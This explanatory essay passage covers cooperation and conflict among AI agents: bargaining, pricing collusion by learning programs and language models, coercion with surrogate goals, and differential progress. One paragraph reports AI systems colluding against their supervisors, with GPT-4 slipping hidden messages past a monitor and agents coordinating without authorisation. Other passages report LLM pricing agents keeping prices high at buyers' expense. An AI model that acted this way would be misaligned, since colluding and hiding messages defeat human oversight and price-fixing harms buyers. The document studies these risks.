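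Whether personal agents narrow or widen differences in bargaining power depends on how evenly matched the two sides are now. A tenant who has always negotiated alone with a professional letting agency gains from even a mediocre agent, unless the agency gains more from its own. Two people who used to haggle as equals over a private sale may become unequal if one has a better agent.

### The planner's view

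Someone who designs the market can fix such a gap, but an agent that works for one person can't, because its job is to serve that person. Dafoe and colleagues call the designer's view the planner perspective. It also falls outside the three pairings, since a planner might not take part in any of the deals. They compare the planner's work to statistical physics, because a planner studies the patterns that many interacting agents settle into and looks for small changes that would steer the agents toward better ones.

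A planner could give every trader in the bike marketplace the same model, ban messages that pose as system instructions, or bring more traders together. Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite showed in 1989 that the loss from traders overstating or understating their values shrinks quickly as a market grows, because a trader who exaggerates is more likely to lose the deal to someone else.

An individual agent can adopt some of this perspective. Dafoe and colleagues cite Dag Hammarskjöld, a former head of the United Nations, who wanted people in international relations to speak for the world, not only for their own countries. The considerate agents in the book test had a similar duty on a smaller scale.

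For now, the companies that make the agents are doing most of the planning. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Clubic reports that France's competition authority called in July for open standards for commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone.

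## When does cooperation among AI systems harm others?

Open standards for commerce between agents would make deals easier to reach, including deals that harm people who have no part in them. Suppose two sellers serve the same group of buyers. In this invented market, both charge low prices or both charge high ones:

| Prices | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
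| High | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |

The sellers raise their combined payoff from 8 to 16 by keeping prices high together. The buyers lose 14, so the total for everyone falls from 28 to 22. This is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, so calling their software "cooperative" is praise or criticism only once someone decides whose welfare counts.

Buyers normally get low prices because the sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. Suppose a seller who undercuts alone earns 11 and leaves the other with 1. Undercutting then pays whatever the rival does. But if the two meet again and again, and any price cut brings low prices forever after, high prices can last when

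8/(1 − *d*) ≥ 11 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the discount factor. This means *d* ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43. Repeated play restored cooperation in the experiments with social dilemmas, and here the buyers pay for it.

### Three ways to fail

The two sellers are colluding, which is one of three types of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable. To demonstrate another type, miscoordination between agents with the same goal, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

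Conflict, broadly defined, is any outcome of a mixed-motive situation where a different outcome could have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. Lawsuits and overfishing are both examples. Collusion is different because the agents succeed at cooperating.

Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' own goals lead them towards the bad outcome and greater skill helps them reach it.

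Checking each agent separately won't rule out any of these failures. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, even if one organisation controls them all. In the invented market, the harm could occur even if each seller's program were perfectly loyal to its owner.

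### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would discover this kind of arrangement by themselves. In their main experiment, two programs set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Using a method called Q-learning, each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation and adjusted one estimate after each round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random.

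The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. The programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on their settings. If 8 is the monopoly profit in the invented market, that would mean 6.8 to 7.6 for each seller instead of 4.

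High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both sellers were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, which helped neither of them. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for prices that stay high because each seller expects the others to punish a price cut. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one pricing program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. This response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

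Researchers still dispute how general the result is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites some later studies that found similar prices can arise because programs experiment too little. Another found that prices may end up competitive if the programs also learn from what other prices would have earned.

The programs were also very slow, needing about 850,000 rounds to settle with typical settings. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a business is unlikely to let its software experiment at random for that long.

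### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that competitors could also exploit the earlier programs, while language models can work in many markets from ordinary written instructions. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and others in which pairs of GPT-4 agents, given a short instruction to maximise long-run profit, soon charged more than the competitive price. The agents mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans, and seemingly harmless changes to the instruction's wording affected how far prices rose.

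Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion among AI agents would last in markets where the sellers differ, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
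| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition policy should encourage a variety of algorithms.

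Lee's results suggest that advice is too simple. Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting, in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If three sellers held at 2.05, the fourth could cut its price to 1.50 and raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, leaving the others with 0.08 each. Even so, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make. Four copies of Gemini's cheap model captured 72%, and four of DeepSeek's captured 24%. GPT-5-nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away too many buyers.

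Mixed-model markets were no less collusive overall than single-model markets. Those that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. So having several suppliers of pricing software in a market offers some protection at best, depending on which suppliers they are. Pairing a language model with a different type of program seems to disrupt collusion more than mixing language models does.

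In Lee's markets with a mix of models, Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which set prices a few cents lower. A regulator who fined the seller that raised prices first would miss the sellers that gained most.

It is less clear that these models collude in the strict sense. Once a mixed market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut by cutting its own price only about one time in five, far less reliably than Calvano and colleagues' programs punished a rival. Some of the high prices may therefore come from a tendency to price high, which a more aggressive competitor could exploit. While that tendency lasts, buyers pay just as much as they would under collusion.

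### Petrol stations and competition law

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and others, which found that adoption raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9% across all areas with some competition and by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Lee reports that in the version published in 2024, margins in the two-station areas rose after both stations had adopted the software but not when only one had.

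That pattern fits collusion well, because a single program can't hold prices up alone, but the evidence is indirect. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so outsiders have to judge it by its prices. The German stations also adopted their software years before companies could use language models for pricing. Keppo and colleagues say that this use is too recent to have produced much public data, although Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

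Competition law usually targets agreements between firms. When two programs respond to each other's prices, there is no agreement in the ordinary sense, and perhaps no one at either firm intended prices to rise. In 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission held hearings on this problem, and the British and Canadian competition authorities published papers on it. Keppo and colleagues quote a more recent warning from a senior US Department of Justice official about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

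The department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, took a more familiar approach. It targeted information sharing between competitors, which may help them coordinate. The experiment in which one seller had less data than the other gives this approach some support, since prices rose by only 7% instead of 22%. But the approach wouldn't apply to sellers whose programs use only public prices.

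Telling the software not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. In another experiment that Lee cites, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A seller also has little reason to write an instruction that lowers its own profits.

### Cooperating against outsiders

Price-fixing is one case of a wider problem that Dafoe and colleagues call exclusion, in which a group gets better at cooperating and people outside it suffer. Reputation systems and cryptocurrencies help criminals trust each other. Firms may work together to extract money from the public instead of producing more, and a more united country may be a greater danger to its rivals.

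Some mechanisms that make machines cooperate exclude outsiders by design. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against everyone else. Suppose ten agents each play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each of the others, and nine of them use this program. Each of the nine earns 1 from each of its eight games with copies, for a total of 8. The tenth can't earn more than 0, however cooperative it is. Its owner is no worse off than if nobody had cooperated, unless she competes with the other nine owners for something else, such as a flat, in which case their gains put her at a disadvantage.

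AI systems might also cooperate against the people who supervise them. Several proposed safety methods have one AI check another's work, which fails if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, without special training, got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, and the researchers had asked them to hide messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinating without authorisation that July.

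### Promises and threats

Dafoe and colleagues also worry about coercion, which means getting something from someone through threats or force. Coercion draws on the same skills of understanding and commitment that cooperation needs.

Suppose Ben can delete Ana's photo archive and demands a payment of 4 to leave it alone. If he deleted it, she would lose 10 and he would lose 2.

| What happens | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
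|---|---|---|
| Ben makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Ben threatens and Ana pays | −4 | 4 |
| Ben threatens, Ana refuses and he deletes the archive | −10 | −2 |

If Ben can't bind himself to his threat, Ana should refuse to pay. After that, he would only lose 2 by deleting the archive, so he has no reason to do it. But if he uses an agent that will certainly delete it unless she pays, she does better to pay 4 than to lose 10. The same ability to make binding commitments that helped Ana's car cross Ben's lane lets Ben take 4 from her here.

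Ana could defend herself by committing first. If her agent never pays and Ben knows it, a binding threat brings him −2, so he won't make one. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, the archive is lost and the total falls to −12. Ben may also misjudge her. If he thinks she will refuse with probability *r*, a binding threat is worth 4(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 4 − 6*r* to him on average, which is positive when *r* is below two thirds. So he may make the threat even if he thinks she is more likely than not to refuse, and sometimes he will have to carry it out.

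### Giving threats a harmless target

One proposed remedy is meant to make the threats that still happen less destructive. Ana instructs her agent to treat deleting a worthless test file as exactly as bad as deleting her archive. Protecting the test file is then what *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) calls a surrogate goal. If Ben threatens the test file instead of the archive, her agent is just as likely to give in as before. But if it refuses and he deletes the file, Ana loses nothing she cares about.

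Suppose the agent refuses half the time, and deleting either target costs Ben 2. On average, Ana loses 7 if the target is the archive but only 2 if it is the test file, and Ben gains 1 either way. Whatever the chance of refusal, Ana does at least as well with the test file, and Ben's outcome is the same with either target. A change in the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off, however the agents would have played, is called a safe Pareto improvement. Unlike a policy of never paying, it doesn't harm Ben or require Ana to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

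Ben, however, has no reason to switch targets, since he gains 1 either way. Ana could give him one by making her agent less willing to pay when he threatens the archive. But if he still ignored the test file, perhaps through incompetence, the agent would refuse more often when the archive itself was threatened. She could instead reduce Ben's loss from deleting the file, but that would encourage threats. If he lost only 1 by deleting it, he would gain from threatening her whenever *r* was below four fifths.

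He also has to believe that the agent really cares about the file. If the agent were only pretending, he would have good reason to go back to threatening the archive. Even when the surrogate goal works, it removes only the waste from a failed threat. The extortion continues, and Ana still pays half the time in this example.

The original theory of safe Pareto improvements assumed that people can't put probabilities on how their agents will play, but most people who delegate a negotiation will have some idea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the theory to people who do assign probabilities. It uses agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings, which is easier when the agents are short programs than when they are language models.

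### Can research favour the helpful skills?

The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund cooperative skills over harmful ones, an approach it calls differential progress. It judges a capability by whether it raises social welfare in a wide range of environments.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some areas of research may be safer than others. An agent can ignore cheap talk that doesn't help it, so improving cheap talk seems more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Hardware that verifies what an agent has observed helps honest agents more than liars. A contract takes effect only if both sides sign, while an agent can make a threat without the other side's consent, so research on contracts may be safer than research on one-sided commitments.

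These suggestions address coercion better than collusion. A contract protects the people who sign it, and the two sellers would want to sign one to keep prices high. They would also benefit from better cheap talk and from hardware that proved neither was secretly offering discounts. For collusion, choosing the right skills may matter less than deciding where agents may use them. The law already sets limits of this kind when it lets firms sign contracts but forbids them to fix prices.

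Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that training can separate cooperative skills from competitive and coercive ones. Cooperation often depends on punishment, which is a form of coercion, and even a contract works partly because breaking it has a penalty. Competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them, but agents trained that way would probably learn to compete and coerce as well.

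Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, and if everyone can take part, few outsiders are left to be harmed. If everyone also gets better at coercion, those gains should partly cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder will win about as often as before. They add that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller groups that lived at others' expense.

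The argument about cancelling out is the weakest of these. It holds for threats that only transfer money, but in Ana and Ben's game the worst outcome came when both could commit. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence has restrained countries with nuclear weapons, but that is a single history, and it could have gone differently.

Sharing the skills widely doesn't determine who gains either. Suppose the buyers in the invented market get agents good enough to organise them. They could then offer each seller 5 to lower the high prices. The sellers would get 9 each and the buyers 10, so everyone would do better than at high prices, and the total would return to 28. But the buyers had 20 before the sellers began to collude, so they are paying 10 to end a harm that the sellers created, much as Ana pays Ben to leave her photographs alone.

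Differential progress may be easier to apply to tests than to skills. The Concordia contest could score agents by their own results because those results tracked mutual gains. In a market, the same method would score the pair of sellers that earns 16 above the pair that earns 8, unless the designers also included the effect on buyers in the score.
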